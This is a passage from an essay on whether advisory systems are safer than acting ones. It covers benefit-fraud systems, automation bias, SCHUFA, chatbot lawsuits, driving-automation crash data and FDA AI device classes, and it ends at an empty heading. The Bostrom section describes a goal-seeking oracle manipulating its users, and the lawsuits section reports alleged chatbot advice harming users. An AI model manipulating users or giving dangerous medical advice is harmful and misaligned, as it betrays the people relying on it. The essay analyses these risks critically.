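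A safeguard that leaves 44% of findings to be reversed later is still a poor one. The agency's interim results, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), help explain why. By May 2017 it had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March therefore seemed to have been earning in March. Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed only about 13% of the findings it rechecked, instead of 47.5%. (It reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the people may really have been working while they claimed.)

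The investigators didn't catch this mistake because it was agency policy. The court noted that staff could make fraud findings themselves, but that they used the same "logic trees" as MiDAS. When reviewers have to apply the same rule as the system, they can catch a typing error or a missing document, but they will repeat any mistake in the rule.

### Australia: removing the officers

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. It took the income an employer had reported to the tax office for a financial year and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period under review, often the employment period the employer had given. Suppose a student earned $26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits from January to June, but the employer gave the whole financial year as the period of employment. Averaging gives the student an income of $1,000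 every fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The government raised a debt unless the student could prove otherwise.

A Royal Commission investigated the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, quotes its account of the earlier process. Officers contacted people, read their files and could ask employers for details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. They handled only about 20,000 files for each year of records. Robodebt's first phase covered 866,857 discrepancies from three years, about 14 times as many per year. The predicted savings depended on handling most of them online, with as little work by officials as possible.

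The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. It concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, in the trade magazine IDM).

Robodebt is good evidence that systems that advise are safer than systems that act. Officers could already use income averaging, but it did limited damage while they had to investigate each case and could get through only a small share of the discrepancies. After the process was automated, the officers who remained could do less to help. A whistle-blower said they weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

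### The Netherlands: officials who couldn't see the reasons

The Dutch tax authority's system left the decision to officials. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate, and an official had to review the high-risk ones by hand. The official received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The model also flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

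An official who can't check how the computer scored an application can either investigate the whole application from the beginning or assume that the score reflects a real problem. The official can't notice that nationality raised the score.

| System | Final step | Scale | What human review did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mostly the system | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed | Staff used the same rules as the software |
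| Robodebt | Mostly the system | About 381,000 people repaid | Very little, by design |
| Dutch risk model | Officials | Tens of thousands of parents in the wider scandal, not all because of the model | Officials checked cases without knowing why the model had flagged them |

The totals show that giving officials the final decision isn't enough to prevent a scandal. But comparing them doesn't reveal which system was most dangerous, because the programmes differed in size and the Dutch figure includes people the model never flagged.

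Human involvement didn't make it clearer who was responsible, either. Two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that the people suing them had no case because MiDAS hadn't decided their claims alone. The court disagreed, since staff had applied the same rules. An agency witness also testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the log labelled each step "batch", meaning automatic, and showed the steps occurring seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency couldn't say whether a person had decided a case, an outside researcher would struggle to classify the case as advice or action.

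### Automation bias

Reviewers with good information and the freedom to disagree can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

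That finding counts against a design that Michigan considered. A consulting firm had advised the state to have MiDAS recommend decisions to an examiner instead of making them. The system would then have been advisory, but agreeing with it would have been easier than disagreeing, because only examiners who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses how often participants agreed with the AI. This is a loose measure, because people should agree with an AI that is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, discusses a stricter measure, which is how often someone makes a correct judgement and then abandons it after seeing a wrong output. This requires recording people's answers before and after the advice.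 *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does so with participants from the public and the US Military Academy, who identify aircraft as friendly or enemy and then receive a recommendation that may be wrong.

The size of automation bias depends on who reviews the system's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Most of the nine used either online workers with no stake in the task (such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend) or experts doing something unlike their normal work. When experts did a task that matched their job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for hospitals but less so for benefits offices, where staff may have the right experience but also have hundreds of cases to close.

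People may also react to advice in ways that a short experiment would miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions when the state introduced a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. An advisory system does little harm or good if everyone ignores it.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

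Automation bias leads reviewers to miss a system's errors, but they can also overrule it when it is right. Whether review reduces errors therefore depends partly on how accurate the system is. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of those errors but overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 new ones and leaves 105, five more than with no reviewer. If the system had got 400 cases wrong, the same reviewer would have caught 160 errors and added 30, reducing the total to 270.

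Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

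Comparing a combination with its better partner is a demanding test, because the combination can lose and still beat the worse partner. A hospital choosing between a doctor alone and a doctor with AI would want a different comparison. But the result is directly relevant to deciding whether to let a system act, since a human check is most useful where the system is weak. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, reviewers are likely to add errors in more cases, unless they become better at knowing when to defer.

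Some errors do more harm than others. If a reviewer at a benefits office overturns a correct fraud finding, the state loses some money, but if the reviewer fails to overturn a false one, an innocent person may lose their wages. A reviewer who makes more mistakes in total could therefore still prevent harm if those mistakes are of the less harmful kind.

### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

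Governments often allow their agencies to use an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that these rules rest on an assumption that legislators haven't tested. He finds three kinds of rule: some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

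Green argues that people mostly can't do what oversight rules ask of them, and that a rule that doesn't work is worse than no rule because it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who signs off on each case, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that their planned oversight works. The public could then review the evidence.

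Some evidence points the other way. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though overruling the system sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had information from the caller and from official records, so they could form their own view of the family. The Dutch officials had the application as well as the score, but they could not tell what the score was based on.

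Another reply is that institutions can create the conditions for good review. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to understand the systems' limits, be aware of automation bias and be able to override or stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

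These replies weaken Green's first objection more than his second. They show that some reviewers catch errors, but a law can't make a busy office work like a well-run one by requiring "oversight". Green's proposal to test the arrangement beforehand would suit both sides. Such a test would also have exposed the problems in all three benefit systems, where reviewers lacked an explanation of the score, permission to check it or a better rule to apply.

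### SCHUFA: when advice becomes a decision

If people nearly always follow a system's advice, the system is making the decisions in practice. The EU's Court of Justice took this view of SCHUFA's credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that any effect on the customer came from the bank's own decision, but the court rejected this argument, according to National Law Review.

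The court relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a customer's score was too low. The court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights, as a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog explains. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, the customer could have asked the bank, but it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but wouldn't have been required to tell the customer.

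The commentary doubts that a score is naturally a "decision", and says the bank's behaviour turned it into one. That makes sense as a way to protect borrowers, but it means nobody can classify the score in advance by looking only at SCHUFA's software. The court also didn't say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank counts as drawing "strongly" on it.

A regulator could measure how often people depart from a system's advice, but a low rate is ambiguous. Loan officers who follow a score 98% of the time may have automation bias, or the score may simply be good. A better test is to mix some deliberately wrong outputs in with the real ones and see how many the officers catch. The Michigan cases are easier to judge because staff followed rules that required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to reply. Those decisions were effectively automated, even with an investigator's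 name on them.

The AI Act handles this differently, since in the European Commission's view human involvement doesn't change a system's class.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

A chatbot that only talks is an advisory system, yet several families blame chatbots for deaths. In one lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).

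These are allegations. Moen's review of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), published by the app maker Veisund, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The only substantive ruling it found was in a case against Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots, which Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The parties then settled, and the case formally ended in October 2026.

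Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging or failing to discourage suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice.

Even if the families win, their cases won't show how often chatbots cause deaths. Many people in distress talk to chatbots. Some of those who died would have died anyway, and others may be alive because of a conversation with a chatbot.

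The cases do show a weakness in the argument that advisory systems are safer. It depends on the recipient being able to check the output independently, as a doctor might catch a mistake in a dosing recommendation. In these lawsuits, the person who had to check the output was also the alleged victim. A patient with epilepsy may not know that a schedule is dangerous, and someone in a suicidal crisis is badly placed to evaluate a chatbot's reply. The label "advisory" covers systems used by doctors and by patients, although only the doctor has the training to catch the error.

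Garcia's case also suggests where courts may find responsibility. The judge held that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas it expressed. She cited its alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. Those features are part of the design around the conversation, so a taxonomy that records only whether a system advises or acts would leave them out.

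### Oracles, tools and agents

Theorists have argued about whether advice is safer than action since long before chatbots were common, mostly with much more powerful systems in mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for orders. A tool is more like ordinary software and doesn't pursue goals of its own.

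Bostrom thought that an oracle would be easier to contain than a genie or a sovereign, but not necessarily safe. If the oracle were much more intelligent than its users and had goals of its own, it could manipulate them through its answers. Its owners could also use honest answers to gain power over everyone else. Manipulation would be a more extreme version of automation bias, in which the oracle exploits its users' trust on purpose.

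Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 essay criticising the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the user free to ignore it. Karnofsky suggested that even a very advanced AI could work this way, calculating which action best served some aim and explaining the likely consequences and alternatives, without taking the action itself. Someone could then check the plan before anything happened.

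The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents. He argued that a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that doesn't. He also argued that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because a system that can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem will learn more than one that passively receives data. If Gwern is right, advisory systems may be safer, but developers will eventually turn them into agents.

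Robodebt fits the economic part of this argument, even though its software was simple. The government's predicted savings depended on removing the officers, so keeping them would have defeated much of the scheme's purpose. A company that has to pay someone to approve an agent's every step has the same incentive to remove that person.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) defend a newer version of the non-agent idea called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would express uncertainty. The system would be designed to understand the world, not to change it or please its users. Bengio and colleagues hope that scientists could use it to speed up research, including work on AI safety.

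They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and the agent could act only if the estimate was low enough. This partly answers Gwern, since companies could keep their agents and add a check that works faster than a person. The guardrail wouldn't remove the economic pressure, because a company could still save money or win customers by accepting a higher probability of harm.

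The proposal also shows that "acting" and "agentic" are different properties. A guardrail that automatically blocks dangerous actions is an acting system because it takes the final step itself, but it has no goals. MiDAS had no goals either, and it still took people's tax refunds. An oracle with hidden goals would be agentic even though it only gives advice. Bostrom and Bengio worry mainly about what a system is trying to achieve, whereas oversight laws mainly concern who takes the final step. A system can therefore comply with the laws and still be dangerous in the way the theorists fear.

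## Do levels of driving automation predict crashes?

Driving is the best available test of whether an autonomy scale predicts harm. It has a natural unit of use, the mile, which benefits offices lack. A researcher who knows how many crashes a class of cars had and how many miles those cars drove can calculate a rate of harm, which can't be calculated from the incident databases. American companies have also had to report crashes involving automation since 2021.

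Even so, we can only partly test whether the levels predict crashes. One company's Level 4 cars have a well-measured crash rate, far below that of human drivers. Level 2 cars are much more common, but nobody publishes an equally good figure for them, and Level 3 cars are so rare that they have almost no crash record.

### What the person in the driver's seat has to do

At SAE Level 2 a person supervises the system, and at Level 3 the person only has to take over when the car signals. PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that supervising still counts as driving, even with both feet off the pedals.

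Levels 3 and 4 differ most when something goes wrong and the person doesn't respond. Suppose a motorway is about to end and the driver has fallen asleep. A Level 4 feature will bring the car to a safe stop by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on the hazard lights and calling for help. A Level 3 feature may be able to do this in some places but relies on the driver in others.

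SAE International's levels of driving automation specify who does which driving task, not how well they must do it, and SAE stresses that the levels are therefore not a ranking. A Level 4 car that often misjudged junctions would still be Level 4. The levels could predict crashes even though they weren't designed to, so we need data to answer the question.

### What companies must report

The main American source is a set of crash reports that companies send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The rules differ by level:

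| Crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | Report the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the hitting |

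These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Under the previous rules, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies had to report Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow, and every crash at Levels 3 to 5, however small. They also had one day instead of five to report the most serious crashes, and several companies often reported the same crash. A Level 2 car that hit a barrier and needed towing, with no injury or airbag deployment, would have counted in May 2025 but not in July. The new rules alone could therefore explain a fall in the totals that summer.

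By mid-May 2022, NHTSA had received reports of 392 Level 2 crashes and 130 at Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) forecasts 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year and 5,425 at the higher levels. About 2,810 of the 5,425 would be for crashes serious enough for the five-day reporting deadline, and the rest would be for minor ones. The higher levels therefore have more forecast reports than Level 2 only if minor crashes are included.

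NHTSA made these forecasts to estimate paperwork. The Level 2 forecast matches what the agency has been receiving, but the forecast for Levels 3 to 5 is far above the earlier record. NHTSA's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 crashes at those levels in the four years to June 2025.

### Why the counts can't rank the levels

Crash counts depend on how companies learn of crashes, as well as on the reporting rules. Driverless fleets carry many sensors, and their operators usually learn of a crash immediately. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars don't transmit data may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA points out that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

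Companies also don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. Manufacturers have put Level 2 systems in millions of vehicles, so these vehicles would have many crashes even if the systems were very safe. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, saying the order is an early-warning system for defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The public files separate Level 2 from higher levels but don't distinguish between Levels 3, 4 and 5. Some companies have also reported Level 2 systems as higher-level ones, or higher-level systems as Level 2.

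A count of crashes also includes many that the automated car did little to cause. Wiacek found that the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one. The automated car may still have contributed to some of these crashes, since a car that stops unexpectedly can cause the one behind to hit it. Judging whether it did requires comparing how often automated cars and human-driven cars are hit from behind.

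### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis and publishes its mileage voluntarily. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

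Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They then raise the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

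The size of the reduction depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although the cars have the same level of automation in both cities. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety features. The reduction would be smaller against sober drivers in new cars, but researchers can't calculate it because they don't know how many miles those drivers cover.

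Waymo's employees did this analysis, using publicly available crash reports and methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, did the best outside check. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and were involved in 64 of the qualifying crashes.

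That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, as Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports. The rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes, the latter almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, so unexpected stops don't seem to have made Waymo's cars unusually easy to hit. The check isn't wholly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo.

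I would put a lot of weight on these results for injuries on city streets, and much less for deaths. Waymo had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. But Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so a few hundred million miles are too few to establish a death rate precisely. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

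### Freeways, recalls and other Level 4 cars

Waymo's comparison doesn't include freeways, where the company has had trouble. Fortune reported that California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported the same month that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on one day, one of which had no fix yet.

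The freeway events involved no crashes, so a crash rate would not include them. A Level 4 label wouldn't have predicted them either, because the cars were also at Level 4 on the city streets. The change of road made the difference, which is why SAE International wants anyone describing a Level 4 feature to state its operating conditions.

Other companies' Level 4 cars may differ greatly from Waymo's. The IIHS data also include Cruise and Zoox, but nobody could calculate their crash rates without their mileage. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them, and Avride later recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. Avride says its incidents per mile have steadily fallen.

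Tesla's robotaxis show that the level can be unclear even after a crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, counts 24 reported crashes in nearly two million driverless miles by September 2026. In five crashes, three of them since the cars went driverless, a remote employee was steering, but Tesla recorded its own system as engaged on the report form. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the employee took control. A researcher who used only the form would blame the automation for crashes in which a person was driving. Reading the crash descriptions might also lead a researcher to question whether the system should count as Level 4.

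### Tesla's Autopilot and the missing Level 2 rate

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 features. NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more, which should have given an attentive driver time to react. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen driver warnings, and NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

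*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths, based on filings that became public in November. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla was able to black out the reasons because NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for their account of a crash.

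The problem extends beyond Tesla. NHTSA is also investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed 3 people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

These investigations show how Level 2 driving fails, but they can't show how often. Motorhead counts 950 crashes in which airbags inflated in Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. Tesla claims that Full Self-Driving has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Both could be true, because the crash rate could have risen and still be lower than that of human drivers.

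Neither figure isolates the effect of the software. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and most of the miles are on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. According to Motorhead, the share of miles on other roads rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and that shift could raise the crash rate even if the system didn't change. A Level 2 crash rate also depends on both the driver and the software, since the driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused.

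A better approach is to compare similar cars with and without partial automation. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, did this for Nissan and BMW models in 2024. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by simpler features such as automatic braking. The studies counted all driving in equipped cars, not just miles driven with the feature on, so they could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

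Taken at face value, the evidence shows that Waymo's Level 4 system is much safer than ordinary driving, while Level 2 has no proven safety advantage. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more autonomy meant more risk. But nobody has compared the two levels on the same roads, and the Level 4 evidence comes from one company.

### Why the middle of the scale may be the most dangerous

Parasuraman and colleagues raised the concern in 2000 that automation erodes its operator's readiness, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described it in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. She added that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the hardest parts to a person, and she concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

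Some invented numbers show how this could make a better system more dangerous:

| System | Dangerous mistakes per million miles | Share the driver fails to correct | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Level 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| More reliable Level 2 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Level 4 | 0.5 | 100%, as nobody is supervising | 0.5 |

In a hypothetical comparison, one system makes a mistake every thousand miles, which keeps its driver alert. A second system makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its driver has relaxed and misses a share of them twenty times as large, so it crashes twice as often. A Level 4 system avoids this problem only by driving well enough that no one needs to step in. If a company removed the driver from the second system, no one would catch its mistakes, and it would have 100 crashes per million miles.

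Experiments support part of this account. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that when the automation worked, more of it improved people's performance and reduced their workload. When it failed, people who had been using more automation tended to perform worse and understand the situation less well. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do, as Level 2 driving automation does.

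Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that this trade-off didn't appear among professional nuclear-plant operators working in a realistic simulator. Those operators had far more training than someone who has just bought a car, so the result may apply more to pilots and plant staff than to drivers. IIHS does see the problem on the road. It warns that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous, that staying attentive is tiring, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

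In Wiacek's data on rear-end crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, cars with no safety driver struck the other vehicle in 14 of 504 crashes (3%). When a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off before impact, the car struck the other vehicle in 14 of 45 (31%). Bad takeovers could explain the difference, but so could safety drivers taking over when a crash already looks likely.

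Bainbridge's argument ought to apply most strongly to Level 3, since the driver may be reading when the car signals them to take over. But only 4 of the 1,493 crashes in Wiacek's analysis involved Level 3 vehicles, all prototypes. The theory that risk peaks at the middle levels of automation is plausible and fits the Level 2 investigations, but crash data can't yet confirm it.

### What carries over to other AI systems

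Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but the argument should apply wherever a person supervises a system that seldom fails. An employee who approves a coding agent's changes all day is in much the same position as a Level 2 driver. The office workers with automation bias in the previous section also had to catch wrong decisions on a screen, which are harder to notice than a stopped lorry.

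Crash rates carry over much less well to general-purpose AI systems. A car has one task, and a mile driven by Waymo is roughly comparable with a mile driven by a person on the same street. A general-purpose system may summarise an email and then reorganise a company's accounts, so counting each as one "use" would be a poor way to measure risk. Waymo also limits its cars to places it has mapped and prepared for, while the owner of a software agent can give the agent access to something new in an afternoon.

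According to Motorhead, California allows Waymo and Zoox, but not Tesla, to charge for driverless rides, so the Level 4 taxis with the most miles there have already satisfied a regulator. We can't infer from their record how Level 4 cars would perform if any company could launch them. Level 2 features face no such test in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. The difference between the levels' crash records may therefore also partly reflect the approval that Level 4 taxis needed.

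Cars also have an unusually simple way to fail safely. A Level 4 car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over and wait, and the definition of Level 4 depends on that ability. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them split between the old system and the new one, which could be worse than finishing or never starting.

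## Do functional classes predict recalls of medical AI devices?

Medical devices allow a second test with a known denominator. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and a separate database of recalls, so researchers can match the two and calculate what share of the devices were recalled. The list had 1,614 devices by September 2026, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). This denominator is cruder than miles driven because it counts products rather than uses, so a scanner in a thousand hospitals counts the same as an app with no buyers.

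### What the software does, and how ill the patient is

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, classifies medical software by its function and the seriousness of the patient's condition. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three functions. Software "informs" if its output won't trigger any action soon, and "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by spotting early signs of a disease. It "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. Function and seriousness together place the software in one of four categories, of which category IV has the highest impact on patients.

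| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Function and condition affect the category about equally, since one step down in either lowers the category by one until it reaches I. Software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, while software with a different function, photographing the lesion to supplement a doctor's other information, is in category III. A risk score for migraine is in category I, while one with the same function for colorectal cancer in high-risk people is in category III.

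The grid doesn't separate software that advises from software that acts. Its first column includes both software that delivers a therapy through a connected device and software that interprets a brain scan for a doctor. The Epic sepsis model would probably be in category III, because it drives care for a critical condition, and so would IDx-DR, because it diagnoses a serious one. The grid does account for who receives the output, since IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support.

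IMDRF says the grid isn't a regulatory classification, and the FDA's recall records don't include its categories, so readers can't directly look up whether category IV software has more recalls. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid with other features that affect risk, including the software's autonomy, the setting and how the software changes after release.

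### When nearly every device is in one class

The FDA assigns devices to legal classes based on their type and how much regulatory control they need. Class I is low-risk, Class II is moderate-risk and Class III is high-risk. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New types of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo process, and Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

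These classes are almost no help in predicting which AI devices will have problems, because nearly all of the devices are in Class II. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) reports 1,341 Class II listings out of 1,357, with 16 in Class III and none in Class I. Even if Class II, with 98.8% of the listings, contained every recalled device, its lift would be only 1.01. Class III could be far more dangerous, but 16 listings are too few to tell. If each had a 5% chance of being recalled, there would be a 44% chance that none were.

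Australia spreads its AI devices more widely across classes. About 20% of its 125 listings are in the lowest classes, 79% are in two middle classes and one device is in the highest. The two countries compile their lists differently, but the contrast suggests that the American concentration comes partly from how the FDA assigns classes.

Radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of the American listings, has finer functional labels. Detection software marks places on a scan that may be abnormal. Diagnosis software assesses what an abnormality is, such as whether a lump looks malignant. Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue and alerts clinicians to them, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. The FDA gives each type of product a code. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the most common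 code among the 211 devices added in July 2025 was for image-processing software, with 58 clearances.

These functions probably differ in risk. If triage software misses a stroke, the scan stays in the ordinary queue and a radiologist still reads it, perhaps too late. If diagnosis software wrongly suggests that a lump is benign, the patient may never have a biopsy. Rowe and colleagues show that people can apply functional labels to these devices reliably. Two of them independently sorted all the American and Australian listings into five functions, such as interpreting images and planning treatment, and agreed closely (kappa 0.94). The study didn't match the functions to recalls.

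Finer labels might help predict recalls, but the evidence is limited and comes from a study of medical devices in general. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026) describes an earlier model that predicted recalls among more than 31,000 devices, and including the product code improved its predictions. The model was 88.85% accurate for higher-risk devices, but accuracy is a poor measure when recalls are rare. Always predicting "no recall" would be correct for about 95% of AI devices.

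### The 2025 recall study

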